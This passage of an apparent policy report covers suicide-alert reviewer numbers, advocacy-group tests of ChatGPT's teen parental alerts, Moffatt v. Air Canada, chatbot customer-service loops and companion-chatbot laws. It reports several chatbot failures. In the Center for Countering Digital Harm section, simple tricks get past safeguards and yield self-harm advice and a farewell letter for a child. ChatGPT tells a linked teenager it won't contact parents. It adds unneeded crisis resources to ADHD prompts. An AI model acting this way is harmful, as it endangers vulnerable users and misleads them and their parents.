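The classifier would correctly flag 1.62 million people and miss 180,000. It would also wrongly flag about 1.2 million of the other 1,198 million users, because even a tiny error rate produces a great many errors in a group that large. That makes about 2.8 million people to review each week:

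2.8 million × 10 minutes ÷ (35 × 60 minutes) ≈ 13,400 reviewers

Changing only the specificity changes the result a great deal:

| Assumed specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.62 million | 12 million | About 65,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.62 million | 1.2 million | About 13,400 |
| 99.99% | 1.62 million | 120,000 | About 8,300 |

Even with a classifier that has 99% specificity, nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. In the last row, there are hardly any false alarms, but OpenAI would still need more than 8,000 reviewers because so many people write about suicide, so better classifiers alone can't solve the capacity problem.

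The real number could be lower, because many people presumably show these signs week after week, and a reviewer who already knows a case may need only two minutes to check it. It could also be higher, because no one can take in months of conversation like Adam Raine's in ten minutes, and reading such material for 35 hours a week would wear most people out. The calculation also leaves out conversations about hurting others.

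Even so, 13,400 reviewers would be one for about every 90,000 users, which is expensive but not absurd. OpenAI was willing to hire hundreds of contractors for Project Lily to rate ChatGPT's ordinary replies, so although reviewing suicidal conversations takes more training, it could surely have more than a tiny group doing it.

In practice, any company will rank the cases and review only some of them. If OpenAI reviewed the top 1% of flagged users, it would need about 134 people on the same assumptions. Most people who write about suicide in a given week won't attempt it, so a small team could do a lot of good if the ranking were accurate. Outsiders can't tell whether it is. OpenAI could publish how many users it flags, how many of them get human review and how long the reviews take, without revealing anything about an individual.

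### The case against more escalation

Reviewing more conversations means strangers read more of what people wrote in confidence. In the example, reviewers would read the conversations of about 1.2 million people a week who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, including novelists, nurses and people who are grieving. These people would lose privacy and gain nothing from the review. The loss is smaller if reviewers see only the relevant passages and no names, but they need a name or a contact before they can send help.

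Users who know about the reviews may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone who is afraid of a call to their mother might write only about their insomnia, and then ChatGPT couldn't even suggest a helpline. This objection is weaker if chatbots replace conversations with other people, as Reiley believes happened with her daughter. If people more often use chatbots because they can't face telling a person, escalation could take away the only place where some of them talk honestly.

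OpenAI could test this by inviting a random half of its adult users to set up a trusted contact and comparing the two groups. A drop in conversations about suicide in the invited group would be hard to interpret, because those users might be feeling better or just keeping quiet. The company would also have to ask both groups, in an anonymous survey, whether they had told anyone else about suicidal thoughts.

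Police visits are the most dangerous form of escalation. In a statement to the *Globe and Mail*, which Edelson PC quotes, OpenAI said that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That is a weak reason not to call the police in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where a chance to prevent the killings mattered far more than distress, but a much stronger one when only the user is at risk. Police shot and killed Alex Taylor after he told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke them into doing so, and a police visit could lead someone else to do the same. OpenAI's decision to keep the police out of most self-harm cases seems right in that respect, but it makes it more serious that there is no one else to send.

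Crisis services have limited capacity too. Spending 20 minutes with each of the 2.8 million people in the example would take trained counsellors about 940,000 hours a week, with more than 40% of that time spent on false alarms. People who called on their own would wait longer. A company that sends large numbers of people to crisis lines should at least help pay for the extra counsellors.

A law that required companies to escalate every case could make these problems worse. If a company faced a penalty for each suicidal user it missed but none for false alarms, it would lower its threshold until it flagged almost anyone who sounded sad. In the table, a fall in specificity from 99.9% to 99% multiplies the number of wrongly flagged users by ten. A requirement to review the most serious cases within a fixed time and publish the results would be less likely to have this effect.

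These objections are weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult, because parents are already responsible for their child's safety and a child has less claim to hide such a danger from them. The objections also apply much less to help that the user can refuse. Wilcox suggests that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. The user would still lose some privacy, but nobody would come to their home, and they could decline to answer. There are far too few counsellors for everyone, so a company would have to reserve this help for the people at the top of its ranking.

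ChatGPT itself could easily do what Whiteside describes, and without telling anyone. It could ask what makes it hard to talk to a particular person, mention that many people in the same situation have found someone to trust, and help write the first two sentences. Rottenberg already had a therapist, so ChatGPT could have helped her write to someone who knew her and was trained to respond.

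## Independent tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents

When Adam Raine died in April 2025, OpenAI had no system for warning parents about what their children were telling ChatGPT. It introduced parental alerts that September and extended them in August 2026, when it announced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. Two advocacy groups have since posed as troubled teenagers to test whether the alerts arrive. In most cases they did not, though the reason is less clear.

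### How an alert should reach a parent

OpenAI automatically gives ChatGPT for Teens to anyone who enters an age between 13 and 17 or whom its systems estimate to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American non-profit that advises families on technology, describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. It isn't a separate app or model. OpenAI was therefore trying to protect teenagers mainly by changing the product around the model.

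Alerts also require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts first. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either of them can send the invitation and the other has to accept it. Either can end the link at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the other protections, but nobody gets an alert about them.

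Alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts. Trained reviewers make the final decision on whether to send one, as they do with Trusted Contact alerts for adults. They look for serious self-harm concerns and, since 10 September 2026, for signs of disordered eating. OpenAI also alerts parents if it permanently closes a teenager's account over violence. It doesn't intend those alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

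The parent gets an email, text message or phone notification that briefly describes the concern and sometimes suggests where to find support, but doesn't include any of the conversation. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The company accepted from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, and wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that this was better than staying silent.

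### New accounts and older ones

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the five weeks before the August launch and half between 25 August and 28 September. It published the results on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Far fewer than 4,000 of the prompts tested the alerts, because many concerned homework, role-play or friendship.

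One test of the alerts used more than a dozen accounts with no history, each linked to a parent account. The testers played four invented teenagers: one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent account received an alert.

The other alerts came during broader testing, in which the group ran hundreds of mental health prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts should lead ChatGPT to suggest a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor.

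| | New accounts | Account used before the launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free | Paid | Paid |
| What the testers sent | Conversations of up to an hour | 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource | 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource |
| Alerts | None | Two | Two |
| Delay | No alert arrived | Three hours and three days after the first crisis message | Less than an hour after testing on the topic |

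Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, parents would not be alerted the first time a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework mentions suicide.

But history wasn't the only difference between the accounts. All four alerts came from paid accounts, while the new accounts were free. OpenAI has no obvious reason to protect paying families better, but the test can't rule out that it does. The dates also don't fit the history explanation especially well. The self-harm alert after the launch came on 28 August, three days into the second round of testing, so that account could have had weeks of sensitive history only if the testers had started using it earlier. The eating disorder alert came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on that kind of alert, so no account could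 have triggered one much sooner, whatever its history.

The figure of two alerts across 450 prompts also overstates the problem, because parents don't want a separate email for every message, and OpenAI had promised alerts for only a few of the many conditions the prompts covered. By this account, the system sent one alert about self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within the hour. The clearer failure is that it sent no more alerts when the testers kept raising both subjects, so a parent who overlooked the first email on either subject would not have received another.

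### The delay after linking

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the testers that alerts can't go out until about three hours after accounts are linked. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company uses this time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't link a teenager to the wrong adult. That is a good reason for a delay, since an abuser linked to a child's account could learn when the child was most vulnerable.

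Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some of the links were less than three hours old during the test and others were older. It stands by its interpretation, but it doesn't give the number in each group, which matters a lot. Suppose the alerts really work half the time. The chance that *n* accounts would all stay silent is then:

0.5ⁿ

If alerts worked half the time, the chance of receiving none from 13 accounts would be about 1 in 8,000, so receiving none would be strong evidence that they work less often than that. If only four of the links were old enough, the chance would be 1 in 16, and the lack of alerts could easily be bad luck.

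Even if the delay explains every missing alert, OpenAI should have made it clearer to parents. It added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the testers had run into it. Parents are especially likely to link accounts on the evening they become worried, and if no alert comes, they may assume their child is fine. This false trust puts the teenager at risk. A line on the screen saying when alerts will start would largely solve this.

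Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made this point more broadly to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. He said that parents who take OpenAI's announcement at face value will hear that the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble".

### What ChatGPT told teenagers in crisis

Several safeguards worked in Common Sense Media's tests. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or extreme dieting. It also refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. Clinicians judged much of what it wrote about mental health to be sound. In a before-and-after comparison, 201 prompts warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies to those prompts that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

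Other results got worse after the launch. The share of replies to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and from 88% to 77% when the subject was suicide or self-harm. Nearly every reply contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. This matters because asking "Are you safe right now?" is one of the quickest ways to find out how urgent the situation is. The group acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these declines.

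OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during this period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. ChatGPT may display more hotlines because more teenagers are using it, or because it shows hotlines to people who don't need them. In the tests, it gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline.

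ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager would reasonably take this as a promise that their parents won't find out, though it may be literally true because the chatbot itself doesn't send the alerts. The therapist characters on Character.AI made a similar promise. ChatGPT could instead say that it can't guarantee secrecy, because OpenAI may alert a linked parent if someone seems to be in serious danger.

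### The Center for Countering Digital Harm test

A second non-profit, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reported worse answers. In its tests, 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The figure rose to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards. The harmful responses included advice on self-harm and a farewell letter for a 13-year-old. The group also said ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a child appeared to be in crisis.

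This seems to conflict with Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally withheld dangerous instructions. The two groups asked different questions and may have defined "harmful" differently. Newsroom America doesn't explain how the group judged the responses or how long it waited after linking the accounts, so OpenAI's objection about the delay might apply too.

If the group judged both sets of responses the same way, the doubling from 41% to 82% is more informative than either figure alone, because a safeguard that fails under simple pressure does little to protect a teenager who badly wants the answer.

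It's hard to say whether ChatGPT has improved. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes a 2025 test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, apparently the same group under an earlier name, classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. The lower figure in 2026 could be due to better safeguards or just different questions.

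Both groups have possible conflicts of interest. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, and Torney called the first parental controls "a good starting point" in the company's announcement. The Center for Countering Digital Harm says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because one group has a reason to favor OpenAI and the other has a reason to criticize it, the finding that alerts often failed to arrive is more credible.

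### What neither test can show

The testers chose subjects where a bad answer would be dangerous, so neither test measures how often ordinary teenagers get a harmful answer. A real teenager may mostly ask about harmless subjects such as schoolwork. The rate of harmful answers across all conversations is surely far below 41%, but even a tiny rate would affect many teenagers because ChatGPT is so popular.

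The tests also can't show why the missing alerts weren't sent. The software may have failed to flag a conversation, a flagged conversation may have gone unread, or a reviewer may have read it and decided against an alert. OpenAI would need a better classifier to fix the first problem, more reviewers for the second and a lower threshold for sending alerts for the third. A reviewer might also have guessed that a new account with such explicit messages was a test.

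The tests also did little to measure false alarms, because they concentrated on teenagers in danger. A system that alerted every parent every day would have done very well on them.

Teenagers who claim to be adults are harder still to protect. Common Sense Media ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and testers sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI didn't move the accounts to the teen version during the test. The company told Fried that it relies on several signals and that the process may take up to two weeks, so a week of testing can't rule out a later switch. Even so, two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in crisis to have weaker protections.

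### Teenagers' interest in privacy

An alert can also hurt the teenager it concerns. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a tester told ChatGPT that the father would react violently if it contacted him. No alert came, which the group counted as a failure, but in real life an alert could have put the girl in more danger.

OpenAI allows each teenager to link to only one parent or guardian, and Trusted Contact is only for adults. Teenagers should be able to add another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom reviewers could alert instead when the parent is part of the problem.

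Teenagers with kind parents have reasons to want privacy too. A 17-year-old may be using ChatGPT to work out whether they are gay, and a false alarm about self-harm could lead their parents to demand to read all their conversations. A teenager who expects this may unlink their account from their parents'. Teenagers also have a stronger claim to privacy as they get older, but Common Sense Media detected no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

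The group wants alerts to include the time of the conversation and more details about it. Adding the time seems clearly right, because the alerts its testers received didn't include it. Further details are harder to justify, because a parent who knows that their child talked about suicide an hour ago already has enough reason to check on them.

### An audit of missed alerts, false alerts and delay

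An independent audit could answer most of the open questions if OpenAI cooperated. Clinicians would write about 400 scripts for simulated teenagers and agree in advance which ones should lead to an alert. Half of the scripts should look alarming but be harmless, such as a request for help with an essay on *Hamlet* or a message from someone grieving for a friend.

The auditors would randomly assign the scripts to free and paid accounts with no chat history, months of homework chats, or weeks of distressed messages. They would wait at least a day after linking each account to a parent's before starting. Some scripts should be a single message and others should run for days, because Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots handled brief exchanges about mental health much better than long ones.

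The main measures would be:

missed-alert rate = crisis scripts with no alert within 24 hours ÷ all crisis scripts

false-alert rate = harmless scripts that led to an alert ÷ all harmless scripts

delay = time the alert arrived − time of the first message that warranted it

The clinicians would have to mark that first message before the test. When the auditors report how many alerts met OpenAI's one-hour target, they should count missing alerts as late, because otherwise a system that caught only the easy cases would look fast.

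If the true missed-alert rate were 20%, an audit with 200 crisis scripts would usually come within about 6 percentage points of it. An audit with 13 scripts could be off by 20 points.

Simulated accounts are less useful for measuring false alerts, which may be rare but still affect many families. If one harmless account in 1,000 led to a false alert, a test with 200 harmless scripts would probably produce none, but about 1,000 in a million families would get one. Clinicians should also read a random sample of real alerts and the conversations behind them, with names removed, and judge how many alerts were justified. They could look for missed cases by sampling real conversations that the software scored just below its alert threshold. Because this would slightly reduce some teenagers' privacy, the samples should be small and the conversations should never leave OpenAI's systems.

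For each simulated conversation, OpenAI would give the auditors the times at which the software flagged it, a reviewer opened it and the alert went out. These records would show which step failed when an alert was missing. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are simulated, or they might take more care with them. The auditors should spread the simulated conversations over several weeks, because they would take up reviewers' time that real teenagers need.

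The audit should also count how many teenagers have a linked parent. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, lists this among the unknowns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of teenagers have linked accounts, that they are as likely as other teenagers to have a crisis, and that the alerts catch 90% of crises on those accounts. Parents would hear about 9% of all crises. Perfect detection would raise this to only 10%, while doubling the share of teenagers with linked accounts would raise it to 18%.

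## Customer service chatbots and the right to reach a person

Most people who can't get past a chatbot to a person want a refund or a corrected bill and aren't in danger. They usually lose money and time. But the escalation gap works in much the same way as in a crisis, and lawmakers have started to limit how long customers can be made to wait for a person.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and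 the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after the trip.

Moffatt bought flights in both directions for about C$1,640 and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the money.

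The case went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

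Air Canada's other main argument, a better one, was that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer, since the correct information was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

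Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot by acting on a wrong answer, but the ruling shows that overreliance isn't always the user's fault. A company might try to avoid the same result by putting a disclaimer beside its chatbot. It's unclear whether that would work, since customers could fairly question the purpose of a chatbot whose answers they can't rely on.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The calculation seems to contain two C$10 errors in Air Canada's favour, and the tribunal's own figures imply damages of C$670.88. Other courts don't have to follow a small claims ruling, but the reasoning would apply to almost any company with a chatbot on its website.

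A better model wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the conversation took place before ChatGPT launched, so the wrong policy was probably in a prewritten reply.

Moffatt had also reached a person on the day of the death. An Air Canada agent said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned whether Moffatt could apply for it later. The award came 15 months after that call.

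### How customers get stuck

In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, examined complaints about banks' chatbots and similar services. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* estimates that 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The ten largest commercial banks all had one.

Many of these chatbots matched keywords to preset replies, so the findings are a poor guide to what current models can understand. But some of the failures had little to do with understanding. One person got a collection notice for a debt they said they didn't owe. The phone system prompted them for account details, and the online chat kept directing them to log in, but they had no account. A modern chatbot would understand the problem, but it couldn't solve it unless the company had given it somewhere to send people without accounts.

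The CFPB calls these "doom loops". Another customer was stuck in one on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. A third spent two weeks trying to reach a person about a frozen credit report that was delaying a mortgage refinancing.

Companies have a financial reason to leave such loops in place. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction compared with human staff. A company that wants these savings may judge its chatbot by a figure that call centres call the containment rate:

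containment rate = conversations that end without a member of staff ÷ all conversations

A customer who gives up raises the containment rate as much as one who gets an answer. At $0.70 each, 1,000 contained conversations save a bank $700. If 24 of those customers each pay a hypothetical $30 late fee because they couldn't reach a person, they lose $720 in total, more than the bank saved, and the bank also keeps the fees.

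Competition doesn't easily fix the difficulty of reaching a person. People choose a bank when nothing has gone wrong, so they don't find out how hard it is to reach someone until they have a problem. As the CFPB points out, this puts companies that pay for good customer service at a disadvantage.

Even customers who get a reply may have to start again with each new agent. A bank's chat service told one customer that it would open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours. The next agent found that nobody had opened the dispute, made the same promise and couldn't give a case number. Two days later the customer was explaining everything to a third agent. It's unclear whether these agents were people or programs, but a shared record of the conversation would have helped either way.

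The last obstacle is staff who can't fix the problem. The preamble to Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), refers to people who call repeatedly and get conflicting information from staff, some of whom have had no specific training. Automated systems can be worse in one respect, since the CFPB warns that they may be less likely than a person to waive a fee.

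Complaints show how customers get stuck but not how often. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a person afterwards because the chatbot had failed to help them. That figure seems too high for everyday banking. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, had handled more than a billion interactions with nearly 32 million customers by October 2022, and many of those customers presumably only wanted to check their balance.

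### Time limits in Europe and the United States

Lawmakers have given customers quite different rights to reach a person:

| | EU rule on financial services sold at a distance | Spain's customer service law | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Sellers of financial services online or by phone, with exceptions | Basic services such as energy and transport, plus other large consumer businesses | Those with revenue of at least $500 million a year, in the July 2026 proposal |
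| When customers can ask | Before signing, and afterwards in justified cases | At any point in a call or chat | When they contact customer service |
| Time limit | No set number of minutes | Three minutes on average, for 95% of requests | 15 minutes, or a later call |
| Status in early December 2026 | Applies since 19 June 2026 | In force, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

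Consumers in the EU have no general right to insist on a person instead of a chatbot, as LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) points out, but they do have that right for many financial services. Under recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), customers dealing with a chatbot should always be able to get free human help during business hours before signing a contract. After signing, they can ask for it only in justified cases, such as a renewal or major difficulties, and if it doesn't place an undue burden on the company. *Distance marketing reforms* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, adds that the help must be in the same language as the information the customer received before signing.

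The directive excludes products already covered by another EU law's rules on explaining the contract, including many mortgages, investments and insurance policies. Consumer credit rules include a separate right to human intervention, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*.

The right to reach a person is strongest before a purchase, when people need it least because the company already has a good reason to answer them. Most of the complaints the CFPB quotes came from people who were already customers.

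EU countries also have to write a directive into national law before people can fully rely on it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) reports that Ireland's minister for finance signed the Irish rules on 3 July 2026, two weeks after they should have started to apply. The European Commission proposed a broader EU consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November, but Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

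Spain's law goes much further. It covers companies of any size in water, energy, passenger transport, post, telecoms and finance, though telecoms and finance mainly follow their own rules. Other consumer businesses must comply if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law also applies to foreign companies serving customers in Spain, so it would cover an airline like Air Canada for its business there.

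These companies can't rely on automated customer service alone. Their chatbots must let customers reach a person from the main menu and at any point in the conversation, and that person must answer in real time. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. If one isn't free within three minutes, the company may call the customer back the same working day. El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026) confirms that companies have 12 months from 28 December 2025 to adapt.

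The three-minute limit is less clear than it looks. Clifford Chance, a law firm, summarises it in *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026) as an average of three minutes in at least 95% of cases. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 60 wait one minute, 35 wait five minutes and the other five never get through. The average wait for the 95 who do is:

(60 × 1 + 35 × 5) ÷ 95 ≈ 2.5 minutes

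The company would comply if the limit applies to that average, but not if 95% of customers must each get an answer within three minutes, because only 60% do. Courts or regulators will have to decide which reading is right.

California has chosen a longer limit. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that businesses will have to try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that businesses can schedule the conversation within one business day. The law probably began as Assembly Bill 1609. MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) gives a revenue threshold of $500 million for that bill, though legislators may have changed it since.

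A Texas proposal, House Bill 914, would only require businesses to tell customers when they are talking to AI, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*. Disclosure would help customers realise they need to look for a person, but they would still have to find one without help from the bill.

### The companies' case

Chatbots answer immediately at any hour, which helps someone who loses a bank card at 2 a.m. They can also shorten the queue for people who need to talk to a person. If a company gets 1,000 enquiries an hour and has enough staff for 300, the other 700 people wait or hang up. A chatbot that settles 700 of those enquiries leaves staff free to talk to everyone else.

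A right to a person on request can undo some of this. If 200 of the customers the chatbot could have helped ask for a person anyway, 500 people will compete for 300 places. The company then has to hire more staff, and it will probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Spain's law limits this problem by letting companies put a chatbot first, as long as customers can leave it. Most people with a simple question will presumably take the chatbot's faster answer.

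The case for chatbots has also become stronger since 2023, because current models can do much more than repeat stock answers to common questions. A good one with access to Moffatt's booking and permission to issue refunds could have settled his claim against Air Canada in minutes. But customers may talk such a chatbot into refunds they aren't owed, so difficult cases will still need staff.

### Why reaching a person may not be enough

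A time limit on answering the phone doesn't guarantee that anyone solves the customer's problem. A company could meet Spain's three-minute limit with staff who only apologise and read out the policy. The law tries to prevent this by requiring training and setting separate deadlines of five days for answering billing complaints and 15 working days for most others. Companies also have to prove they complied, which matters because a customer can rarely show how long they spent on hold.

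Most companies covered by the Spanish law will have to publish a yearly evaluation of their customer service and pay for an outside audit of the figures, which should give a much better idea of how long people wait than complaints do. Banks are exempt from this part of the law, although they have their own supervisors.

The Spanish law applies to products that customers pay for, so a ChatGPT subscriber in Spain could probably demand to speak to a person at OpenAI's support service, but someone on the free plan probably couldn't. The right to reach a person might have got Allan Brooks a proper reply sooner, though a support worker trained to handle billing would be a poor substitute for crisis help.

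For ordinary disputes, it may be more effective to make sure the delay doesn't cost the customer anything. If a bank's records show that someone asked for a person before their payment was due, the bank could cancel the late fee automatically. Losing $30 each time it failed to answer would give the bank a much stronger reason to answer. Spain has a similar rule for continuing services such as electricity. A company generally can't cut a customer off while it is still considering a complaint about the reason for the cut-off.

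## Laws and lawsuits that treat chatbot design as the cause of harm

A refund can usually make up for what a customer loses to a bad customer service chatbot, but not for a death or weeks of delusion. To prevent those harms, some lawmakers have passed rules on how companion chatbots must work. Families and American states have also sued chatbot companies under much older laws on defective products and deceptive selling.

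### California's companion chatbot law

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), describes it as the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots. Most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for customer service, productivity or similar purposes, as well as simple voice assistants and video game characters that talk only about the game. The law clearly covers Character.AI. It probably covers ChatGPT too, since many people use it for more than work and its memory helps it sustain a relationship, but OpenAI could dispute this.

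A company can't let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the details of this protocol online. It must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

If SB 243 had been in force then, ChatGPT might have met the law's duty to refer Adam Raine to crisis resources, provided it did so as often as OpenAI says. His parents also allege that it helped him with a suicide note, which would have been much harder to defend. But the law doesn't require anyone at the company to read a worrying conversation, alert a parent or find out whether the user called the hotline.

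When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Character.AI's users typically spent less than three hours a day on the service, so a typical teenager wouldn't have seen the three-hour reminder even if they did all their chatting in one sitting. Allan Brooks chatted for far longer, but he wouldn't have been entitled to a reminder because he was an adult.

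The word "knows" also gives companies a reason to avoid checking users' ages closely, because a company that identifies more minors takes on more duties. The law would protect more children if it also covered users whom a company has good reason to think are minors.

Adults get less protection. A company only has to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

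From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and which protocols they use for suicidal users. The state will publish data from these reports. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports a million of them could be reaching 90% of suicidal users or 10%. A better measure would be:

referral rate = suicidal users who got a referral ÷ all users who expressed suicidal thoughts

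Companies can't know the second number exactly, but independent auditors could estimate it from a sample of conversations. However, according to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers replaced the bill's third-party audits with self-reporting and exempted some products, and the bill lost some support as a result.

People who suffer an injury because a company violated SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Companies that comply with the law can still face other claims, including the product liability claims described below.

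### New York's law and the federal response

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, slightly earlier than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect users' suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. California's law requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts but doesn't separately require the company to detect them.

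Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or say which efforts are reasonable beyond making a referral. It's therefore unclear whether a company would break the law by missing a warning sign that was obvious only in light of earlier conversations.

New York also requires companies to tell users they are talking to AI. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. That is about $5.5 million a year, a trivial amount for a company like OpenAI, so a court order to change the product would matter much more.

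The federal government may challenge laws like these. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to fight state AI laws in court, partly on free speech grounds. The order also threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous AI rules. It may make other states hesitate to pass similar laws, though it doesn't override state law as an act of Congress could.

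### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

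Regulators don't have to prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. But the other conditions are demanding. Suppose a chatbot has information showing that a man is two months behind on his rent, and it talks him into a ruinous loan. The harm may well be significant, but the company could argue that the chatbot would have recommended the loan to anyone. The company could also dispute that his situation qualifies, since the Act's example of an economic vulnerability is extreme poverty. The Act doesn't list loneliness or grief as vulnerabilities.

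The Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and this ban may cover some of those cases. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks either one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

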